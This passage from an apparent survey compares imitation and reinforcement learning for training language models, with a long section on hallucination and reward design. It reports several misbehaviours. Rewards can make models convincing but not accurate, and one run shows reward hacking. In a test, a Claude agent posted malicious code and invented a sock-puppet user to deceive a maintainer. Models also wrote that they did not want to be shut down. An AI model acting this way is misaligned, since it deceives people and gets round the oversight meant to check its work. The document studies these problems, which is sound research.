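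Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that imitation can at best make a model as good as its demonstrator. In one example, a model learned to use a search engine from thousands of records in which an expert searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The trained model wrote neat queries, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. According to Verma, it had learned what searching looks like without learning when a second search is worthwhile. More records wouldn't have solved the problem, because whether to search again depends on the question and the results, and no dataset covers every case.

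The limit isn't quite as strict as Verma suggests. A model usually learns from many people, whose mistakes can cancel out. If five demonstrators each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that gives the most common answer could therefore do better than any one of them. But choosing the most common answer doesn't correct errors that most demonstrators share, or provide a skill that none of them has.

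Training on feedback can make a model better than its demonstrators only if their answers could be improved and the reward is accurate enough to identify better ones. When judges can't tell which answer is right, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, this training can make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

The model's existing abilities may also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. Verma found that reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but lowered the share of problems they solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. The models were small and trained with rewards that a program could check, so the result may not carry over to large models or to rewards learned from preferences.

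### Demonstrations contain no negative examples

Goldberg bases another argument on learning theory. A learner who sees only correct examples depends on which ones the teacher chooses. A careless teacher can leave out the examples that would rule out a wrong idea, and the learner has no way to find out that the idea is wrong. A learner who can try something and ask whether it is right will discover the mistake, as long as the teacher answers truthfully.

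Suppose every demonstration answers a factual question in one sentence. A model could learn to answer factual questions in one sentence or to answer everything in one sentence, and both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. If the model then answers a request for a letter of condolence with a single sentence, a judge can mark the reply as bad, which rules out the second rule.

The teacher could also have included a letter among the demonstrations. The argument is strongest when nobody can predict which wrong idea a model will pick up, because feedback then addresses mistakes the model actually makes. Demonstrations lower the probability of other answers, but they don't distinguish harmless alternatives from serious errors.

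Using negative examples doesn't require PPO or a separate reward model. DPO, for instance, lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to chosen ones. Goldberg counts any method that uses an outside source of scores as reinforcement learning, which includes DPO. In arguing for reinforcement learning, Goldberg puts less weight on negative feedback than on the claim that imitation teaches models to make things up.

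### Summaries trained both ways

Stiennon and colleagues provided an early test of the case against imitation by training models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times larger over the users' summaries 43% of the time. On a separate seven-point scale, labelers gave the top score to 45% of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model, compared with 20% from a supervised model of the same size and 23% of those written by Reddit users. The supervised model therefore scored close to the people it imitated, while the feedback-trained model scored higher than they did.

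The feedback-trained models also did better on news articles, which neither they nor the supervised Reddit models had trained on:

| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
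| Highlights from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |

Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage on Reddit posts. On news, the extra 48 characters account for a fifth to a half of the gap between the two Reddit-trained models, based on the paper's estimates of how ratings rise with length.

A bigger problem is that the two methods used training data from different people. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, without instructions. The feedback-trained models started from such a supervised model and then learned from the choices of paid labelers whom the researchers had carefully trained. Labelers from the same project then judged the results, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the models trained on labelers' choices.

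In a fair test, the labelers would have spent as many hours writing summaries for supervised training as they spent comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say they couldn't afford it, because the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. Their experiment shows that choices made by trained labelers can improve a model that imitates casual writers, but not how good a model could become by imitating the trained labelers.

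The experiment also provides little evidence about which fault of imitation mattered most. Compounding errors probably mattered little, since the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens and all the models scored highly for coherence. Occasional poor demonstrations may not have mattered much either, because the researchers sampled from every model at a temperature of zero. The largest improvement was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary included. This fits the idea that labelers could recognise a more complete summary than Reddit users usually wrote.

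### InstructGPT, Llama 2 and LIMA

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers, so the supervised model was trained to imitate the contractors rather than internet text. Labelers still liked the models trained with reinforcement learning best, followed by the supervised models, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 alone. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prompt about 71%.

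Those two percentages measure the combined effect of demonstrations and reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 had neither. The ranking of the models suggests that reinforcement learning added something, but again the models didn't receive equal amounts of human data, because the final ones used the labelers' rankings as well as the demonstrations.

Many researchers on Meta's 2023 Llama 2 project initially preferred supervised training, because a demonstration provides information about every token and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. But the team stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, having found that the supervised model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote by hand. It then put more of the annotation effort into comparisons.

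The team's explanation combines two of the arguments above. Annotators varied a lot in how well they wrote, and a supervised model learned from their worst work as well as their best. The skill of the best writers also limited how good the model could become. Annotators were more consistent when they compared answers, and the reward model soon learned to give the worst kinds of answer low scores. This is a first-hand account of why a large developer switched, but the team didn't run an experiment with equal budgets either.

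"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", also from 2023, supports the opposite conclusion. It describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. People judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The paper argues that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to present it.

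LIMA weakens the argument from poor demonstrations, since careful selection removed most of them. But the percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The researchers also acknowledged that carefully chosen examples take a lot of effort to produce and that LIMA was less robust than commercial models. The compared models also had different pretraining, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning would have added to LIMA.

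### Comparisons with equal budgets

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of training examples at sizes from 100 to 20,000 and varied the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. They used DPO for most of their preference training, so the results concern preference data more than reinforcement learning.

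With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preference data. For summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations worked about as well as training on 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

Preference pairs can also be cheaper than demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce their mathematics data, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. At those prices, the smaller dataset would cost about $7 and the larger one about $40. Human labor would cost far more, and the ratio between the two prices could be quite different.

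Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, while the preference data favoured step-by-step solutions in a set format. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, so the model had difficulty learning such a different style. Weakening this penalty helped only a little, but using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before DPO raised results on mathematics by 15–20%.

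The summarisation test comes close to the one that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford, and uses their comparisons. But its demonstrations are again the Reddit users' own summaries, so it doesn't show what trained labelers could have achieved by writing summaries themselves. The test also equalises the number of examples rather than the amount of work, and writing a good summary may take longer than choosing between two. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of parameters added to each.

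Drawing on experience, Verma similarly recommends imitation for teaching a format, a tone or a fixed procedure, and for tasks where nobody can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is worth the effort when the task depends on judgment, the outcome can be checked, and the developer wants to do better than the available demonstrations. An unreliable reward, however, can be worse than none. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

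### The dispute among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some have argued that work on RLHF did more harm than good. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work.

Christiano argued for RLHF even though he thought imitation worked nearly as well for the products of the time. He wrote that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues alone. His main reason for working on RLHF was that the simplest plausible plans for aligning AI involve people evaluating what a system does and training it to do what they rate highly. More ambitious plans, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same methods. Researchers therefore needed to get the basic version working before they could find out where it fails.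 He expected simple versions to run into trouble, perhaps fatally, because some consequences are too hard for people to evaluate.

Some critics objected that RLHF had made language models more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race. One critic, who credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, estimated that ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to a convenient chat interface and a better underlying model.

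They also disagreed about whether imitation could have produced a usable product. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Another participant suggested that the two methods are about equally good at producing good answers and differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. That would fit the argument about negative examples, but nobody in the exchange had a controlled comparison.

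Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training models not to look bad. Christiano replied that developers can still study models trained without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its judges. Wen and colleagues later ran experiments of this kind.

### Whether imitation is safer

Some critics think imitation is inherently safer. A model that imitates people produces the sort of text people write, and nothing in its training favours an answer because it pleases a judge. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, which can include flattery, concealment and manipulation.

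The KL divergence gives a rough idea of how strong this selection can be. If a share p of a model's answers pass some test, keeping only those answers produces a divergence of log(1/p) from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14 nats from the supervised model. Filtering the supervised model's answers would produce that much divergence only if about one in 1.2 million passed. This comparison overstates the pressure to please, because reinforcement learning also changes a policy in ways that don't affect its score.

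Christiano agreed that models trained with RLHF would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, including by harmful means. But he doubted that an equally useful imitator would be safer. To make an imitator more useful, developers have to steer it, for example by labelling its best answers "good" and asking for more with that label. If one answer in 16 gets the label, a perfect imitator of the labelled answers is 2.8 nats from the original model, and it too has been selected to please the labellers. Christiano suspected that the difference in safety was small, and said that measuring it would take experiments.

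The critics' evidence was mixed. Some blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in text-davinci-002's output, but OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated examples. Others cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF wrote that they didn't want to be shut down. The same study found much the same behaviour in large models that had only been pretrained, presumably because people write such things. Training a model only to imitate therefore doesn't make it safer than the people and characters it imitates.

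### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

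*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) connects the warning to how developers train models. In Field's paraphrase, Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

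The example supports a worry that extends beyond learned preferences, because an agent can pursue success at a task in this way whether the reward comes from people or from a program. Rogero (2026) makes the same connection in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treating user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code.

The warning is consistent with Christiano's defence of RLHF in 2023, when he already thought that simple versions might fail on problems that people can't evaluate. His view has changed mainly in how soon he expects the danger. The warning is also not an argument for going back to imitation. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had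 better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

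## The argument that imitation teaches models to make things up

In a talk in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more specific argument against relying on demonstrations. A demonstration may contain a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, and training the model to copy it can teach the model to answer whether or not it has the relevant information. The result is hallucination, which is false or unsupported output presented as fact. Goldberg wrote up the argument the same month and considered it the most important reason to use reinforcement learning.

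### From demonstrations to made-up answers

The Decoder, a news site that covered the talk, reports that Schulman compared a pretrained model to a network of connected facts. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to turn those facts into answers. If a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", the network probably contains that fact already, so the model learns to give answers that are in its network. Another demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model learns to name a film that is not in its network.

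The argument has four premises. A model has some sense of what it knows. The people who write demonstrations can't see what the model knows. Training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know. A reward can penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a document, where the model is given the same text as the demonstrator, or to writing a short story, which doesn't need to be true. When a demonstration answers a factual question and the model hasn't learned the answer, Goldberg sees two possibilities. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may learn a general habit of answering such questions, which amounts to making things up.

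Leo Gao, who later worked with Schulman on the over-optimisation study described earlier, had made a similar argument in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose that what a demonstrator writes, x, depends on a fact, h, that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A perfect imitator then writes x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

where P(h) is the probability the model gives to each possible version of the fact. This is equivalent to picking a version at random and then writing as confidently as someone who knew it was true. If a model is 60% sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and otherwise believes it was 1859, and the demonstrators always state a year, the imitator states 1869 60% of the time and 1859 the other 40%. It never says "I don't know". Its probabilities reflect its uncertainty accurately, but the reader sees only one confident sentence.

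### When "I don't know" pays

A reward can make guessing costly. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c):

| Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

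If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model with 60% confidence in the Suez date gets an average reward of 0.6 for answering, so it should guess. If they carry a penalty of 3, the average reward for answering is −0.6, so it should abstain. By contrast, supervised training on the demonstration "1869" makes that answer more likely whatever the model's confidence.

The rule assumes that the model can't learn the answer itself from the reward. If training repeats the Suez question often enough, the policy will learn which year scores well. The threshold matters for how training generalizes to new questions, where the policy can rely only on its own confidence.

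Goldberg also points out that a model may never say "I don't know" during training, which would leave no abstentions to reward. The KL penalty adds to the problem. If the starting model abstains once in a million answers, the reward for abstaining is 1 higher than for guessing, and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, even the best policy abstains only about 2% of the time. Goldberg suggests first using supervised training to make abstention more common, then reinforcement learning.

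Schulman proposed a similar division of labour, in which demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. But if the penalty c for a wrong answer is 9, a model that is 85% sure should abstain, even though its answer would usually be right. Goldberg calls the risk of too much abstention an open problem.

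### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct. This was true of 36% of the questions.

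The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

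After 50 passes the model had learned all its training data, and the unknown facts had clearly reduced its test accuracy. When half the data consisted of unknown facts, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. When all of it did, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On the questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

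accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the number of known facts the model has learned as a share of the whole dataset, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, where the coefficients on K and U were 3.2 and −3.0.

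One reader of Goldberg's note objected that if fine-tuning updates the whole network, it should simply teach the model the new facts, as pretraining does. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that the model does learn them, but slowly, and that it becomes less accurate on other facts. The results also show that developers can largely avoid this harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning data.

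The reason accuracy falls is less clear. The experiment counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so it can't easily separate a model that has learned to guess from one that has forgotten facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a third possibility, that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Another test by Gekhman and colleagues supports the guessing explanation. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the test questions it answered was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes. But learning one repeated phrase is easier than learning thousands of separate facts, so this training may also have disturbed the model's existing knowledge less.

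### What models fall back on

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to questions they can't answer. They reasoned that a model can reduce its training loss on such questions by learning the blind guess that fits them best on average. It should then give the same guess when later asked unfamiliar questions.

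They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over all four letters, its predictions moved toward an even split among the four.

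The team compared three sets of labels for trivia questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more false answers as questions became less familiar, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more. A third model saw as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions didn't depend on familiarity. Adding "I don't know" labels therefore isn't enough, because they have to match what the model knows.

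Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two different rewards. Both gave 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. In general, answering pays when the probability of being right exceeds

[r(abstain) − r(wrong)] / [r(correct) − r(wrong)]

This threshold is zero for the first reward and 60% for the second. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward but worse than the 0 under the second. As expected, on unfamiliar questions the first policy increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. Both used the same algorithm, so reinforcement learning reduces guessing only if the reward makes abstaining worthwhile.

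### Supervised training that takes account of knowledge

These experiments support the premise that models have some sense of what they know. They also weaken the premise that developers can't tell what a model knows, because repeated sampling gives a usable estimate of it.

Gekhman and colleagues' model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the test questions at the peak. It answered 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and abstained on the other 41%. The ordinary model answered 43% correctly and 57% wrongly. Training the model to abstain therefore lost about 7 points of correct answers and avoided 35 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile whenever the penalty c is above about 0.2. The model's accuracy on the questions it did answer was 61.8%, but would have stayed near 43% if it had abstained at random.

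Developers could apply any threshold this way. To match the 75% threshold that a penalty of 3 produces, they could sample 16 answers to each training question and use the correct answer as the label if at least 12 samples are right, and "I don't know" otherwise. The method needs an answer key, but so does rewarding correct answers. Goldberg's claim that truthful answers to knowledge questions require reinforcement learning is therefore too strong, at least for short answers.

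Another supervised option is to train only on facts the model already knows. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to the model's pretraining knowledge. In Gekhman and colleagues' own tests, though, a model trained only on facts it always got right reached 40.5% accuracy, lower than the 43.6% for one trained on facts it sometimes got right. Removing unknown facts also removes the questions that could have taught the model to abstain.

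Developers could also train the model on answers it wrote itself, since these are less likely to contain facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite work in which a model trained on answers from its own pretrained version was more factual than one trained on answers written with the help of retrieved documents. The documents improved the answers but apparently introduced facts the model didn't know.

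All of this is harder for long answers. A biography may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so a good demonstration has to leave out only the unknown ones, and such demonstrations are expensive to write. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to classify their dataset. The labels can also go out of date, because training changes how confident the model is.

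### InstructGPT's hallucination figures

A commenter on Goldberg's note pointed to results that seemed to contradict it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, reports how often models made up information in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text. The rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the supervised model and 17% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%.

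Another commenter replied that the supervised model was ahead only at the largest size, and only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with a nine-point gap in OpenAI's figures, which combine the results for models of different sizes.

These results contradict the claim that RLHF always reduces hallucination. The RLHF model hallucinated more than the supervised fine-tuned model, though both hallucinated less than GPT-3. The results don't refute Schulman's argument, which concerns questions that a model answers from memory. In summarisation, the demonstrator and the model have the same source text, so imitation shouldn't teach guessing.

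Ouyang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA bear more directly on the argument. This benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers gave the models six example questions with answers, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, or both. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

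| Prompt | Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Examples | InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| Instruction | Supervised | 25.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| Instruction | InstructGPT | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |
| Both | Supervised | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Both | InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

With only the examples or only the instruction, InstructGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative, and fewer false ones, than the supervised model. It would therefore score higher whatever the penalty c for a wrong answer. With both, the supervised model was more cautious, so InstructGPT would score higher only if c were below about 0.45.

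The results on knowledge questions favour RLHF, but they aren't a clean test of Schulman's argument. TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model repeats popular errors, which it may have absorbed as true, rather than whether it admits to not knowing an obscure fact. Training InstructGPT also used more human data than training the supervised model did.

### Why preference rewards can still favour guessing

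Schulman acknowledged that the reward models OpenAI was using didn't provide the signal his argument called for. They learned which of two answers people preferred, but not how much better it was. The Bradley–Terry model does produce larger and smaller gaps between scores, but the size of a gap reflects how consistently judges choose one answer over the other.

Suppose 95% of judges choose a correct date over "I don't know", and 73% choose "I don't know" over a wrong date. The fitted reward gaps are 2.9 and 1, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more than 25% sure. If the two percentages were swapped, the threshold would be 75%. The ranking of the three answers is the same in both cases.

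Judges who can't check facts create a bigger problem. Suppose they always choose "I don't know" over a date they can see is wrong, but otherwise choose the date 80% of the time. If they notice only 30% of the wrong dates, a wrong date beats "I don't know" 56% of the time and gets the higher score. A policy trained on that reward should always guess, however unsure it is. "I don't know" would score above a wrong date only if the judges noticed more than 37.5% of the errors. Reward models can add a bias of their own toward confident wording, as the earlier tests of hedged answers showed.

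On the podcast TalkRL, Schulman said that noisy labels worried him less than consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. He described WebGPT, a project in which people judged detailed answers on subjects they might know nothing about. The answers came with quotations from web pages, so the judges could check whether a source supported each claim. Citations make such answers easier to judge, but only for claims that a trusted source covers.

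Developers can also tell judges to value honesty about uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues did this, and suspect it is one reason InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. The instruction may have made hedging more common without matching it to how reliable the model's answers were.

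A reward model may also have to judge facts it hasn't learned. Kang and colleagues showed that reward models, too, fall back on a blind guess in such cases. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data are correct, the reward model gives high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. Reinforcement learning would then reward the policy for making things up on the subjects it has learned least about.

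To avoid this, they trained a reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built on. That model tends to make mistakes about things it doesn't know, so most unfamiliar answers in the data had low scores. They compared this "conservative" reward model with one trained on answers from GPT-3.5. An automatic fact-checker gave each answer 2 points for every correct fact and −3 for every wrong one, so including a fact paid only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. These were the average shares of facts that were true:

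| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The policy trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims than the one trained with the standard reward model, and about as many true ones. Part of the advantage may have come from training the reward model on answers that resembled the policy's own. The comparison with supervised training is also unequal, because only the reward models learned from the fact-checker's scores.

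### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, place much of the blame on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the case where c is zero, so a model scores best by answering every question, like a student guessing in an exam. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will favour models that guess, even if they don't intend to.

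OpenAI's announcement of the work compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

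Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the confidence t required to answer, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the earlier rule rearranged, so a required confidence of 75% gives a penalty of 3. Stating the threshold also lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and be cautious about a drug dose. The researchers want this scoring used in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the mainstream ones still rewarded guessing.

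Their analysis also implies that demonstrations can't explain the whole problem. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the pretraining text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. These errors arise before anyone writes a demonstration, so Schulman's argument can at most explain why later training adds to them or fails to remove them.

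### Rewards for accuracy and calibration

Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward has the same flaw as those benchmarks. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that this training cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct response, restored much of the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

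*TruthRL* (2025) tests the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. Across four tests of factual knowledge, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with a right-or-wrong reward. NVIDIA trained its factuality specialist on a similar reward.

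A model can also state its confidence and leave the decision to the user. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and earns

r = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and its value there is p². The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence accurately, and it still earns more by being right more often. At 60% confidence, saying so earns 0.36 on average, while claiming to be certain earns 0.2. This reward made the models' stated confidence much more accurate without lowering their accuracy, whereas a right-or-wrong reward made it less accurate.

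A reward for long answers has to measure more than accuracy, because a policy can avoid errors by saying very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines the share of claims that are true with measures of detail and relevance. On six benchmarks, training with this reward lowered the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and made answers 23% more detailed.

Grading only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained models to search for evidence and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For a correct "supported" or "refuted", the model earned the full reward only if it cited all the evidence in the answer key, and half the reward if it cited more than half of it. This kind of training beat supervised fine-tuning in most of their tests. "Not enough information" earned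 the label reward only when it was the correct label. The larger models tended to avoid that label and give a definite verdict.

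## Whether reinforcement learning itself is needed

Most arguments against relying on imitation do not establish that reinforcement learning is needed. A model can learn from people's comparisons, from bad answers or from its own mistakes without PPO. RLHF combines several components, and researchers have begun to test them separately.

### Four ingredients

Preference labels record which answer a judge chose. Negative examples are answers that training makes less likely. On-policy answers are ones the current policy has just written, whereas offline training uses a fixed set that someone collected beforehand. A policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO, samples an answer y and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

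A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely, and the advantage A(x, y) is the reward for y minus the average reward for that prompt.

| Method | Preference labels | Negative examples | On-policy answers | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| SFT on best-of-n samples | Through a reward model | No | If sampled afresh | No |
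| Offline DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Online DPO | Usually through a reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Through a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SFT on written demonstrations has none of the four. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has all but preference labels, and much of the evidence below comes from work on it.

SFT and reinforcement learning differ less than their names suggest. If the advantage is 1 for good answers and 0 for all others, the policy-gradient update is the same as SFT on the policy's own good answers.

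The same record can also be used for training in different ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, consider a writing assistant whose users correct its drafts. Developers can train the model to imitate the corrected draft, treat that draft as preferred to the original, or use the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches the model to copy any faults the user left in, whereas a preference label implies only that the correction was an improvement. A penalty based on the number of changed tokens would be small for replacing "1859" with "1869", even if the error was serious. Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the users, the data and the model. In tests with simulated users, they trained several policies in different ways and used the users' edits to choose among them, which worked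 better than relying on any one kind of feedback.

### The puzzle of the extra step

RLHF first fits a reward model to human choices and then uses it to train a policy, while DPO fits the policy to those choices directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the extra step should ever produce better results. By the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset can't add information about its source. A reward model can therefore lose some of the information in the judges' choices, but it can't add any. The new answers that the policy writes during training don't add human judgments either, because the reward model scores them.

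Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy. The simplest version of the proof replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The best policy for a reward r is then

π_r(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

so for any two answers to the same prompt,

log π_r(A | x) − log π_r(B | x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

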